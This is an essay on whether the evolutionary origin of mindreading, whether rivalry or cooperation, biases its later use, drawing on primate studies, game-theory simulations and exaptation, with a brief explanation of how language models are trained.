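# Does the Evolutionary Origin of a Social Capacity Constrain Its Later Use?

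## Mindreading and two accounts of why it evolved

Mindreading, also called theory of mind or mentalizing, is the ability to work out what another agent perceives, wants, intends or believes. Human adults do it constantly, mostly without noticing, and several other species, including the great apes, probably do some of it. Researchers have argued for about fifty years over why it evolved. One family of explanations starts from rivalry within social groups, and the other starts from cooperation. A more basic dispute is whether the reason an ability evolved still affects how it is used. If mindreading evolved because it helped individuals beat rivals, people might still use it most readily when they want to win. Alternatively, its history might make no difference once the ability exists. The question now extends to AI language models, which acquire their social skills through training on human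 text.

Suppose Ana leaves a cake in the kitchen cupboard and goes out, and her flatmate Ben moves it to the top of the fridge. When she comes home and starts opening cupboards, Ben infers that she does not know where the cake is. He could use this inference to help her by pointing at the fridge, or to teach her that food is now kept there because the dog has learned to open cupboards. He could also use it to cheat her by saying the cake is finished and eating it later, or to hide the cake better while she looks in the wrong place. The same inference supports all four actions and does not determine which one he will take.

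A capacity is what an agent is able to do, as distinct from what it tends to do. A motive is a state that moves an agent towards a goal, such as a wish to help or to win. Ben has the same capacity throughout but could have any of several motives, and an observer can easily mistake one for another. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, gave three bonobos a version of the kitchen problem. The apes pointed to hidden food more often when their human partner had not seen where it went. They got the food once the partner found it, so they may not have been pointing to help. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, also questioned whether they have the capacity, since they might simply have learned when pointing brings a reward. The same doubt applies to deception. *Spontaneous Innovation for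 Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* gives the example of a raven that goes through the motions of storing food in front of onlookers while keeping the food in its beak. If the raven has learned how onlookers usually react, it may mislead them with no idea of what they believe.

An animal's motives also differ from the reasons for which evolution favoured its behaviour. Old World monkeys groom unrelated companions, who later support them in fights. This support explains why the tendency to groom spread, but the monkey itself may want only company. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, says that in primate social life in general, the ultimate benefits are selfish, while the means may or may not be altruistic. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls this separation motivational autonomy. Even if an ability evolved because it served selfish ends, it does not follow that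 animals use it selfishly.

### Outwitting rivals

The competitive family of explanations owes most to the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) observed that apes solve hard reasoning problems in laboratories but seem to face very few in the wild. Humphrey spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying an experienced animal, and neither takes much reasoning. Natural selection tends to remove capacities that have no benefit, so the surplus intelligence had to be useful for something, and Humphrey thought it was useful for dealing with other apes.

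Humphrey argued that each member of a group gains from keeping the group together and also from exploiting the others in it. Because the others react, an animal has to look ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies, as in chess, and do so on thin evidence that keeps changing. If outwitting opponents leads to more offspring, any heritable trait that helps with it will spread. Since the opponents belong to the same breeding population, the average opponent then becomes cleverer, and an animal needs the trait just to keep up. Humphrey called this a ratchet and expected it to stop only when social arguments took more time than animals could spare.

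Humphrey proposed that the chief role of intellect was to hold society together. He thought the chess comparison failed in one respect, because social animals' selfishness is tempered by sympathy, by which he meant a tendency to make another's goals partly one's own.

In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten reprinted Humphrey's paper and similar ones, together with newer field studies, in *Machiavellian Intelligence*. The book gave its name to the hypothesis that social intelligence evolved chiefly for managing and outwitting rivals and allies. Byrne has complained that readers take the name too literally. Machiavelli advised his prince to be friendly and generous as long as this was useful, and Byrne and Whiten meant the term to cover alliances, reconciliation after fights and returned favours as much as deceit. In one of their examples of deceit, a young monkey sees an adult monopolising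 a good patch of food and screams as if under attack. Its high-ranking mother rushes in and drives the adult off, leaving the food to the youngster.

In its most general form, the hypothesis predicts that highly social species will be more intelligent than solitary ones, other things being equal. Some evidence supports this. Among primates, and among some other mammals that live in lasting groups, species with larger groups tend to have larger brains. The hypothesis does less well at predicting mindreading. Byrne points out that most monkey politics requires only good memory, recognition of individuals and quick learning, not the ability to represent what others have in mind. The best evidence for mindreading outside humans comes from great apes and from some crows and parrots, none of which live in especially large groups, and many monkeys live in larger ones. Defenders have answered that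 chimpanzee groups constantly split and merge, which makes companions harder to keep track of. But spider monkeys live that way too and have shown no sign of mindreading, while gorillas usually live in cohesive groups and seem to be typical apes in their mindreading. Byrne concludes that the hypothesis fails to predict which species mindread, at least when group size is used as the measure of social complexity.

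In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) ask why primates stay in groups if group life mostly means being exploited by neighbours. Deer and antelope that gather in herds on rich pasture also have plenty of others to exploit, yet they show neither the scheming nor the large brains. Dunbar and Shultz suspect that Machiavellian behaviour is a consequence of living in large groups, where there are many victims, and that something else holds the groups together.

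### Working together and raising children

The psychologists Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello proposed in *Cooperation and human cognition* (2007) that competition drove the evolution of primate cognition in general, but that cooperation drove the evolution of whatever is unique to human cognition. They named this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that children's thinking takes shape in joint activity with other people. The central notion is shared intentionality. Two people carrying a table have it when they share the goal of moving the table, understand each other's part in the job, and will help each other do it.

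Moll and Tomasello admit that they have no detailed history, but they sketch two stages. First, early humans became more tolerant, perhaps because groups drove out or killed their most aggressive members. People could then forage and eat together with less fighting. Second, in this friendlier setting, selection favoured individuals who were better at forming joint goals, communicating helpfully and assisting a partner. The account pairs skill with motive at nearly every step. In this view, infants inherit a readiness to share and help, along with the ability to understand what others are attending to. They do not inherit the idea that two people can see one thing differently. That idea comes from attending to things together, so a child who grew up alone on a desert island would never arrive at it, despite having the biological preparation.

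Several predictions follow. Apes should show their social understanding more readily when they are competing than when someone is trying to help them. Children should take part in joint activities eagerly and skillfully by their second year. They should come to understand false beliefs later, through years of conversation with people who know and notice different things.

Dunbar and Shultz have three objections to Moll and Tomasello's hypothesis. First, they think Moll and Tomasello misread other primates, because monkey and ape groups are also cooperative arrangements, chiefly against predators, and so cooperation cannot be what sets humans apart. Second, they regard a hypothesis built for a single species as special pleading. Third, they note that it does not explain why group size varies across primates or why brain size follows group size so closely. Extending the hypothesis to all primates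 would not help, because a species either has Vygotskian intelligence or lacks it, whereas brain size varies by degrees.

The complaints about special pleading and brain size would count heavily against a general theory of primate brains, but Moll and Tomasello are explaining what humans added. Dunbar and Shultz themselves allow that this account may describe how ordinary primate social intelligence rose to the level that large human societies need. The objection about primate groups is more serious. If monkeys and apes had been cooperating against predators all along, then Moll and Tomasello are wrong that competition came first and cooperation later.

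In a second cooperative hypothesis, the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy traces the distinctive human appetite for social contact to shared child care. Hawkes (2023), in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, combines Hrdy's idea with her own work on grandmothers. Human mothers have babies at shorter intervals than other great apes, and human children cannot feed themselves after weaning. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, many staple plant foods lie underground, and small children are not strong enough to dig them out. Hawkes and her colleagues found that when a Hadza mother had a newborn, the grandmother's foraging supported the older children. An ancestral infant raised this way depended on several adults and competed for their attention with siblings close in age. Infants who were good at catching and holding an adult's interest got more food and care,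 and more of them survived.

This would lead us to expect human babies to become eager to engage with people while their brains are still very immature and long before they could join in any adult cooperation, and they do. Hawkes also uses it against Tomasello, who now accepts Hrdy's view but elsewhere explains slow human childhood partly as an adaptation to a cultural way of life. Hawkes objects that a way of life humans did not yet have cannot explain how they began to differ from other apes.

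Hrdy's hypothesis is usually classed as cooperative because it rests on adults sharing the care of children. But the infants compete with each other for limited care, and they do so by charming adults. Dunbar and Shultz doubt the importance of shared care because the small South American monkeys whose males help rear young have smaller brains than expected. This is evidence against shared care as a cause of large brains, and Hawkes attributes large human brains to slow development instead. The monkey evidence is less relevant to Hrdy's claim, which is about what infants want from other people.

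A third version, which stresses teaching and learning, holds that mindreading evolved because it helped people extract knowledge from one another. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, tried to test this against the Machiavellian hypothesis in an experiment with 280 children aged three to seven in and around Vancouver. Each child watched two adults play three rounds of a game. One adult, the proposer, divided four stickers between two baskets, and the other chose a basket. Before dividing the stickers, the proposer performed pointless actions, such as tapping each sticker twice and shuffling them. The child then took over as proposer for four rounds against the same partner.

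The researchers varied what the children saw so that a copier and a strategist would play differently. In one condition the proposer always split the stickers two and two. An even split does not reveal which basket the partner would have liked, so a strategist should play like children in a control group, who could not see the division, while a copier should split evenly. The children mostly copied, even where it sometimes lost them stickers. Those who were better at mindreading copied fewer of the pointless actions, but they were no better at using what they had seen to win stickers.

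Baimel and colleagues take this as evidence for the cultural hypothesis over the Machiavellian one. It is useful evidence about how young children use mindreading, but to draw conclusions about origins from it, we also have to assume that whatever drove the evolution of mindreading should still be visible in what children first do with it. The researchers state that premise openly. However, it is a version of the disputed claim that a capacity's origin affects its later use, so anyone who doubts that claim can accept every result and draw no conclusion about why mindreading evolved.

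### Networks that evolved in cooperative dilemmas

The hypotheses so far treat competition and cooperation as separate pressures. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, tested by computer simulation what happens when animals face both at once. They used two standard games in which a player either cooperates or defects, that is, withholds cooperation. Each pair of players met for many rounds, with these payoffs per round:

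| What the two players do | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| Only one cooperates | 1 to the cooperator, 7 to the defector | 2 to the cooperator, 8 to the defector |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (a payoff of 7 rather than 6) or defects (2 rather than 1). Food sharing can have this structure, since the giver loses food and the receiver gains it. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. Each would prefer the other to dig, but digging alone is better than staying stuck. Hunting together can work like this. A player does best to defect against a cooperator (8 rather than 5) and to cooperate with a defector (2 rather than 1). Without repetition, evolution would therefore reduce cooperation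 to zero in the prisoner's dilemma and to 23 per cent of moves in the researchers' version of the snowdrift game. Repetition changes this because a player can respond to its partner's earlier moves.

Each simulated animal was a small artificial neural network. Its inputs were its own payoff and its partner's from the previous round, and its output was its probability of cooperating in the current one. It could have up to ten "cognitive" nodes, each of which added up weighted inputs and squashed the sum into a value between 0 and 1. Each cognitive node could have a "context" node attached, which stored its earlier value and fed it back in the next round, so the network built up a memory. A network with no cognitive nodes could not react to anything and repeated its inborn first move every round. McNally and colleagues measured intelligence by the number of nodes.

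Each population had fifty networks, and every network played every other. A network's fitness was its mean payoff per round minus a penalty that grew with the number of nodes. Networks left offspring in proportion to their fitness and then died. Mutation altered the offspring's connections and sometimes added or removed a node. The simulation ran for 50,000 generations, ten times for each game. It included no reward for intelligence itself, so a bigger network could spread only if it played well enough to raise its payoff by more than the added penalty.

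Bigger networks did spread, in cycles. In a population of defectors, a network that can react to its partner can gain by cooperating only with partners that cooperate. Reacting requires nodes, and selection for intelligence was strongest as cooperation rose from the level expected without repetition. Once cooperation was common, networks that cooperated unconditionally did nearly as well and avoided the fitness penalty for extra nodes, so they multiplied. They were also easy to exploit, so plain defectors returned, along with exploitative reactive strategies such as the false cooperator, which cooperates at first and then defects, and cooperation fell again.

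The arms race arises because the reactive networks evolve in response to one another. A network with memory can recognise what sort of opponent it faces and adjust. Opponents then benefit from disguising their strategies, which favours better recognition. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence rose with the share of reactive strategies already in the population. The correlation was 0.20 for the reactive networks that played roughly tit for tat (do what the partner did last). The sequence differed in the prisoner's dilemma, where unfriendly reactive strategies did most to increase intelligence while cooperation was rare, and friendlier ones did most once at least half of all moves were cooperative. At that stage the correlation for strategies like tit for tat reached 0.55.

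It is hard to say what the intelligence in these networks was for, because the same nodes let a network find a trustworthy partner and exploit a naive one, and both advantages contributed to their selection. Although this intelligence evolved in cooperative dilemmas, it did not bring a greater tendency to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the more intelligent populations cooperated somewhat less on average, and in the snowdrift game there was hardly any difference. In both games, the more intelligent populations had a wider range of cooperation, with higher peaks and larger swings.

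The simulation supports only limited conclusions. The networks responded to payoffs and did not represent anyone's beliefs, so they did not mindread. They also had no motives apart from their strategies, so the simulation cannot show whether real animals under the same pressures would also have evolved a liking for their partners. It does provide a worked example in which the question "cooperation or competition?" has no single right answer.

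### From conflict to shared interest

Deception can grow out of cooperation more directly still. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a population of conditional cooperators, who pay a cost *c* to give a partner a benefit *b* and try to refuse anyone who defects. They make mistakes, and cooperate with an open defector in a share *s* of meetings. A tactical deceiver defects too but pays a cost *d* to conceal it, and the concealment works with probability *q*. The deceiver therefore receives cooperation in a share *q* + *s* − *qs* of its meetings with cooperators. When deceivers are rare they spread if

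*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*.

When *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, a cooperator earns 1.0. If concealment works 80 per cent of the time, a deceiver earns 1.26 minus the cost of deceiving, so deception spreads if that cost is below 0.26. If concealment works only half the time, a deceiver earns less than 0.9 and deception cannot spread. If deceivers take over, open defectors soon replace them, because no cooperators remain to fool. Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if cooperators get better at spotting deception as it becomes more common.

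McNally and Jackson then compared 24 primate species, scoring each from 0 to 3 for the presence of coalitions, food sharing and care of others' young. After controlling for brain measures and research effort, they found more reports of tactical deception in the more cooperative species. They acknowledge that most of the reports were anecdotes, and the comparison is a first test at best. The model itself is harder to dismiss. Baimel and colleagues cite it as the formal version of the Machiavellian hypothesis, although in the model deception is only worthwhile once there are cooperators to deceive.

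In *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025) treat cognition as a way of reducing uncertainty. They place the Machiavellian and Vygotskian hypotheses at opposite ends of a continuum from conflict to cooperation. Near the conflict end, an animal gains by reducing its own uncertainty and by increasing everyone else's, for instance through deceit. At the cooperation end, the uncertainty comes from having to coordinate on a joint goal.

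The cases they collect suggest that the extremes may not be the most cognitively demanding. Western Australian magpies live in groups where several females breed, relatedness is low, and members choose how much to help with the young. Magpies from larger groups do better on cognitive tests. Pied babblers live in groups of relatives where only the dominant birds breed, and group size makes no difference to their test scores. Woodpeckers in large, stable, cooperative groups have smaller brains. When interests coincide almost completely, partners can safely be predictable, and neither has much to work out. Individuals have more to work out when they need one another but want different things, as the simulated networks did.

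That makes a purely competitive or purely cooperative origin unlikely for social intelligence in general. If mindreading evolved under both pressures, any bias it inherited need not favor only one of them. Moll and Tomasello's narrower claim could still be true, since humans could have evolved cooperative motives late, on top of an older, mixed inheritance. Finding out whether they did requires evidence from children and apes, which a model of payoffs cannot provide.

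### What an origin might constrain

People who say that an origin "constrains" a capacity can mean different things. They may mean that it limits the capacity's scope, which is what the capacity can do at all. A species that evolved to track what rivals can see might never come to represent a false belief, however useful that would be. Moll and Tomasello make a claim about scope when they argue that only creatures capable of joint attention can understand differences in perspective.

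They may instead mean its trigger, the circumstances that set the capacity off. An animal might be able to work out what a partner knows but do so only when food is at stake. Humphrey argued that because human intellect evolved for dealing with people, it also starts up in situations where there are no people to deal with. In his example, a gambler keeps betting on red after a run of losses, applying otherwise sound social reasoning to a roulette wheel as though it would eventually respond to his persistence.

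Or they may mean the motives that evolved alongside the capacity and tend to accompany it. Examples are Humphrey's sympathy, the infant's appetite for attention in Hrdy's account, and the wish to share and help in Moll and Tomasello's. A motivational bias is a lasting tilt in what triggers the capacity or in the motives that accompany it. The origin-bias claim is that such tilts persist because of why the capacity evolved.

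Evidence for one kind of constraint is not evidence for another. A chimpanzee that reads rivals better than helpers would have a competitive trigger, but it might not wish anyone harm. A person might notice others' ignorance most sharply when competing for a job, yet want only to explain when they notice a colleague's ignorance at any other time. Conversely, someone with a strong wish to help may be poor at seeing what help another person needs. And a capacity with unlimited scope could still come with strong motives that determine how its owner mostly uses it.

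### How a language model learns

Language models originate in training rather than evolution. A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and is far larger than the networks that played the prisoner's dilemma. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, and so are the predictions.

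Training then corrects the parameters by gradient descent. The computer takes a passage, lets the network predict the next word, and measures the error by how little probability the network gave to the word that actually follows. A common measure is the negative logarithm of that probability: a network that gave the right word a probability of 0.1 has an error of 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 has an error of 0.7. Calculus shows, for every parameter at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers it:

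new value = old value − step size × slope of the error.

The computer repeats this over an enormous number of passages. A step that improves the prediction of one passage may slightly worsen the prediction of another, but over many steps the parameters settle at values where the network predicts well across the whole collection.

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict text, most of it written by people. It is not trained separately in mindreading. But the text contains many characters who act on false beliefs, such as by looking for something in the wrong cupboard, and a network that tracks what a character knows will predict the next line better than one that does not.

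Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Developers may give it examples of good answers to imitate. They may have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then train the model towards the kind the judges preferred. They may also set tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests, and reward success. Most of these methods again adjust parameters by gradient descent, but to improve a different score. A pretrained model can continue a story in which Ben points to the fridge or one in which he says the cake is gone. In post-training, developers try to control what the model does when the person looking for the cake is a user.

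## Exaptation: origin and current use as separate facts

Biologists have used the word "adaptation" both for a feature that natural selection built for what it now does and for any feature that now helps its owner survive and reproduce, however it arose. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba (1982) proposed separate names in *Exaptation*. An adaptation, in their usage, is "any feature that promotes fitness and was built by selection for its current role". An exaptation also helps its owner now, but selection built it for some other role or did not build it at all. Co-option means recruiting a feature for a new role.

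An exaptation can start as an adaptation that takes on a new use, or as a side effect of something else that selection never favoured for any use. Gould and Richard Lewontin had named such side effects in 1979 after the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where round arches hold up a dome. Artists filled the spaces with mosaics, but the builders did not choose arches to make room for them.

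Feathers are the usual example of an old adaptation put to a new use. Gould and Vrba repeat, without endorsing, a history in which feathers first kept small running dinosaurs warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and only later were feathered arms used for flight. The black heron of Africa also uses its wings to fish. It stands in shallow water with its wings spread forward like an umbrella, and the shade helps it see fish. Its wings look no different from those of close relatives that do not hunt this way, so the wing is an exaptation for fishing. The posture seems to be inherited and is an adaptation for fishing. Gould and Vrba wrote that a running, feathered ancestor of birds would show that feathers came before flight. Fossil hunters in China have since found flightless dinosaurs with simple feathers, beginning with *Sinosauropteryx* in 1996.

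### Darwin, Nietzsche and the hyena

Darwin discussed the idea of exaptation before the term existed. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he concluded that the open seams between the skull bones of young mammals came from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later took advantage of them because they help the head through the birth canal. His evidence was that young birds and reptiles have the seams too, although they hatch from eggs. He also thought that the swim bladder of fish had taken on a new function and turned into the lung. Biologists now think that lungs came first and swim bladders evolved from them.

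Nietzsche made a similar point about institutions in *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887). In section 12 of the second essay, he complains that historians of punishment find some purpose in it, such as revenge or deterrence, and then assume punishment arose for that purpose. He held that the cause of a thing's origin is very different from its eventual use. Whoever gains power over a practice reinterprets it for new ends, which obscures or erases its earlier meaning. He thought the same was true of bodily organs.

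The spotted hyena shows how easily biologists can mistake a trait's current use for its origin. The female has an enlarged clitoris that looks almost exactly like a penis. When two members of a clan meet after time apart, they stand head to tail, lift a hind leg, and sniff and lick each other's genitals for ten to fifteen seconds. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, could think of no other purpose for the female's organ and inferred that it evolved for the greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that it could have begun as a side effect of androgens, hormones that enlarge the clitoris before birth, and been used in greeting only later. High androgen levels might also explain why female spotted hyenas are larger than males and dominate them. A 1979 study had already reported that female spotted hyenas have as much androgen in their blood as males, unlike females of related species. But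 when scientists later gave pregnant hyenas drugs that block androgens, their daughters still developed the organ. Androgens therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and hypotheses about exaptation need testing as much as those about adaptation.

Cancer research offers a current example. Elephants rarely get cancer, and many researchers have concluded that they evolved special mechanisms to suppress it. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue that selection favoured the general upkeep of body tissue and that cancer resistance was a by-product. They think gene names have encouraged the mistake. BRCA2 is named after breast cancer, but fungi also have a version, which takes part in the cell divisions of sexual reproduction.

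In all these cases, someone reasons from what a thing does now to why it arose. People often reason the other way about mindreading, arguing that because it arose for rivalry, or for cooperation, we must still use it chiefly for that. But if a feature can acquire a use it did not evolve for, we also cannot tell from its origin alone what it does now. Its origin may still be a reason to expect one use more than another, but we need evidence of current use to confirm that.

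### Is the word necessary?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected in 1995 that the distinction is trivial. Every adaptation, traced back far enough, developed from something that had a different use or none, so every adaptation is also an exaptation. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (Mayer 2015), a post on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog, makes the same objection using penguins. A penguin's flipper is a modified wing with solid, flattened and sharp-edged bones, all adaptations for swimming. The wing was itself a modified dinosaur foreleg. Mayer calls this sequential adaptation and thinks that "exaptation" misleads people into treating a flipper as a single thing without a history.

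Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, add that selection usually acts on a trait for several reasons at once, and that the balance among them shifts with time and place, so there may be no moment when a trait stops being for one thing and starts being for another. They would reserve "exaptation" for cases where someone deliberately reassigns a function, as when engineers took microwaves from radar and used them to heat food. They also counted articles in evolutionary biology and found "exaptation" becoming less common relative to "adaptation" between 1997 and 2012. Other biologists find the concept more useful, and *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* (2012) describes it as ordinary textbook biology.

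Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998), in *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels*, accept that the distinction is a matter of degree but still want to keep it. Feathers have features that hold in heat and seem to contribute nothing to flight, which would be hard to explain if feathers had evolved for flying.

The critics have a stronger case against the word "exaptation" than against the distinction between origin and current use. Mayer's account of the flipper depends on distinguishing selection for flight from selection for swimming. But the objection does weaken the assumption that a trait has one origin. If ancestral apes kept track of what their rivals could see, and early humans later refined the same ability while foraging together, "the origin of mindreading" could mean either episode, and the competitive and cooperative accounts could each be right about a different part of the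 ability's evolution.

According to Gould and Vrba, a co-opted feature seldom works perfectly in its new role, and selection then improves it through what they call secondary adaptations. Buss and colleagues point out that once feathered arms could carry an animal through the air, selection would have favoured more aerodynamic feathers, stronger flapping muscles, eyes suited to fast movement and feet suited to landing. Selection also has to maintain features it does not change, because mutations gradually degrade any feature that no longer affects fitness.

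The most recent selection on a capacity may therefore matter more than the selection that first shaped it. If the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees read minds mainly to compete, its human descendants have had more than five million years in which that bias could weaken or reverse. If the bias has lasted, it could be because it stayed useful, because it did too little harm for selection to remove it, or because other things had come to depend on it.

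### New uses and unlimited uses

Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, denied that it had built the human brain. He thought people in "savage" societies had the same mental equipment as Europeans but left most of it unused, and selection cannot build for future use. Gould and Vrba credit Darwin with seeing the flaw in this argument. A brain that selection built for one complex set of tasks can do others because it is so intricate.

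Gould and Vrba also write that the brain can work in an unlimited number of ways unrelated to the pressures that built it. Their definition of exaptation does not support "unlimited". A heron can use its wings to fly and to shade the water, but not to dig. One new use proves that the old use was not the only possible one, but how many others there are depends on how the feature is built. Anyone who argues that mindreading can serve any goal therefore needs separate evidence that it is that flexible, as well as an account of motives, such as de Waal's motivational autonomy.

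Even if the human brain grew large by accident, selection could still have shaped what people do with it, including how they read minds. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which human brain size is a spandrel. In the model, selection acts directly on the number of mature follicles in the ovaries, and larger brains and long childhoods evolve as by-products. If the model is right, neither rivalry nor cooperation explains why human brains are so big.

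Buss and colleagues also ask what does the co-opting. Natural selection adapted feathers for flight over many generations. Reading and writing are too recent to have evolved that way, so people must have put existing abilities to new use for reasons of their own. A tennis player grips the racket with a hand that evolved for gripping other things, and may play to make friends or gain status. A full explanation of tennis has to cover both how the hand evolved and why people want to play.

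The same is true if Ben uses mindreading to sell insurance or write a novel. He can do either even if it never helped his ancestors, and Buss and colleagues would call it an exaptation only if it had come to serve reproduction. But his reasons for doing it draw on motives that also evolved, and such motives can outlast the conditions that favoured them. People still crave fatty food, for example, in places where too much of it makes them ill. Exaptation therefore does not rule out the version of the origin-bias claim that concerns motives.

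### How an origin can still constrain

In bodies, much of an old use often survives a new one, although Nietzsche expected the new use to obscure or erase it. Mammals breathe through nostrils above the mouth, but their lungs lie below the gullet, so air and food have to cross, and people sometimes choke. Mayer traces this layout to our reptilian ancestors and remarks that no engineer would have chosen it. Mammals evolved a bony palate that lets them breathe while chewing, but the passages still cross. Selection cannot redesign an animal from scratch, because every intermediate stage has to do at least as well as the one before.

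The philosopher William Wimsatt described another reason why old features persist, which he called generative entrenchment. A feature is entrenched to the extent that later steps in development depend on it. Changing it disrupts those steps, so selection tends to preserve it even if it no longer serves its original function. For example, cells in an early embryo take a path that leads to either hair or feathers. Gould and Vrba note that, as far as anyone knows, no descendant of the first feathered species has evolved fur.

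Social habits might become entrenched too. In *Mindreading, Mindshaping, and Evolution*, Mameli (2001) describes how the expectations people form when they read one another's minds can change the person they are about, as when adults treat a baby as a typical girl or boy and the child grows to fit. Mameli hypothesizes that important parts of human development, including language learning, came to rely on being treated in this way. Mindreading would then be hard to lose, because children would need adults who did it, but this would not by itself entrench a preference for competing or for helping.

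Reading shows that old structure can shape a new skill even when selection has had no time to act. Writing is little more than 5,000 years old, and until recently most people could not read. Yet the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues found that readers of very different scripts rely on nearly the same patch of cortex, on the underside of the left hemisphere. In people who never learned to read, this area responds to things such as objects and faces. Dehaene's neuronal recycling hypothesis is that a cultural invention has to take over brain circuits that already do something similar, and that the quirks of those circuits carry over to the new skill. For example, the visual system treats an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which helps people recognize a cup whichever way its handle points. This makes it harder for children to tell *b* from *d*, and many write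 letters backwards at first.

Most of them stop after some practice, so training can overcome this inheritance. The cortex's earlier role in recognising faces also affects only how people read, not what they choose to read. If mindreading is like reading in this respect, its origin could explain which inferences come easily but not what people use them for.

### Reading one's own mind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2009) argues in *How we know our own minds* that people have to work out their own thoughts as well as other people's, although most assume they know their own directly. In his account, mindreading evolved for dealing with other people, and self-knowledge came from turning it inward.

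An ability that evolved for reading others has to work from outward evidence, such as what people do, what they say and where they are looking. When people turn it on themselves, they can also use inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but they still have no direct access to their beliefs and decisions. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others*, calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory. If the words "the cake is on the fridge" run through Ben's head, he has to interpret them as something he believes rather than a line he is rehearsing for Ana, and he does this too fast to notice.

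Much of the evidence comes from people's mistakes about why they acted. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right hemisphere of a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. He stood up, and when they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The instruction had not reached his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech.

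An onlooker might have offered the same explanations. If people had an inner detector for their own reasons, we would expect them to notice when it failed. Instead they gave a plausible story and believed it. On Carruthers's view, such errors are traces of the origin of self-knowledge, much as reversed letters are traces of an older visual system. That origin would limit what people can find out about themselves, but not their purposes in looking, which include apologising, planning and winning arguments.

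These mistakes do not prove that all self-knowledge is interpretation. The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, which is harder to know than what one wants at the moment. People might have direct access to many of their thoughts and guess only when that access fails.

The main rival view puts self-knowledge first. The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that people detect their own mental states and then understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Some monkey experiments seem to support this order. A monkey picks the longest of several lines and then bets on whether it was right, and it bets more sensibly than chance would predict. Researchers have taken this as evidence that monkeys can tell when they are unsure, even though they seem unable to represent what other monkeys know. Carruthers replies that an easy choice feels good, and that animals in a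 good mood take more risks. A monkey could then bet well without thinking about its own mind.

*Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-wrote, tested both ideas on people. Participants judged which of two patches was a lighter blue or had more dots. In one version they then reported how confident they were, and in the other they placed a bet, as the monkeys had. The first experiment compared 25 autistic children and teenagers, who as a group did less well at mindreading, with 25 others of similar age and IQ. The autistic group's confidence reports were less accurate, but their bets were not. In the second experiment, adults did the same tasks while also doing a mindreading task, which made their confidence reports less accurate but did not affect their betting. A third experiment added other distracting tasks to check that distraction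 alone was not responsible.

The results suggest that explicit self-knowledge draws on the same mental resources as mindreading rather than on a separate system, and that good betting does not require self-knowledge. There is also some developmental evidence for the link between self-knowledge and mindreading. *The future of metacognition research* notes that children learn to report their confidence at four or five, around the age when they begin to pass mindreading tests, although it also cites contrary evidence from a study of autism.

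But shared resources do not show which use came first. Nicholson and colleagues concede that a different self-first theory could also predict their findings in autism, if difficulty understanding one's own mind caused the difficulty understanding other people's. Goldman can also cite errors as evidence of origin, since adults tend to overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share, as one would expect if they start from their own minds and project outward. Infants may have the opposite bias. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* (2024) endorses the psychologist Victoria Southgate's proposal that babies are biased towards other people's perspectives, and takes it to support the view that children read others' minds before their own. Neither bias settles the evolutionary order. Adults could rely on their own knowledge because it is readily available, and babies could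 attend to other people because they depend on them.

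## The argument that mindreading serves any goal

The exaptation argument applies the distinction between origin and current use to mindreading. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Mindreading gives an agent beliefs about what others perceive, want, intend or believe.
2. A belief alone does not set a goal.
3. Beliefs about others are available to whatever goals the agent has.
4. Therefore mindreading can serve any goal, whatever it evolved for.

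"Any goal" has to mean any goal that other minds affect, since knowing what Ana believes will not help Ben boil an egg. With that restriction, the conclusion follows regardless of how mindreading evolved, because none of the premises is about evolution. Anyone who thinks the evolutionary history matters has to show that it makes one of the premises false.

### Beliefs and feelings

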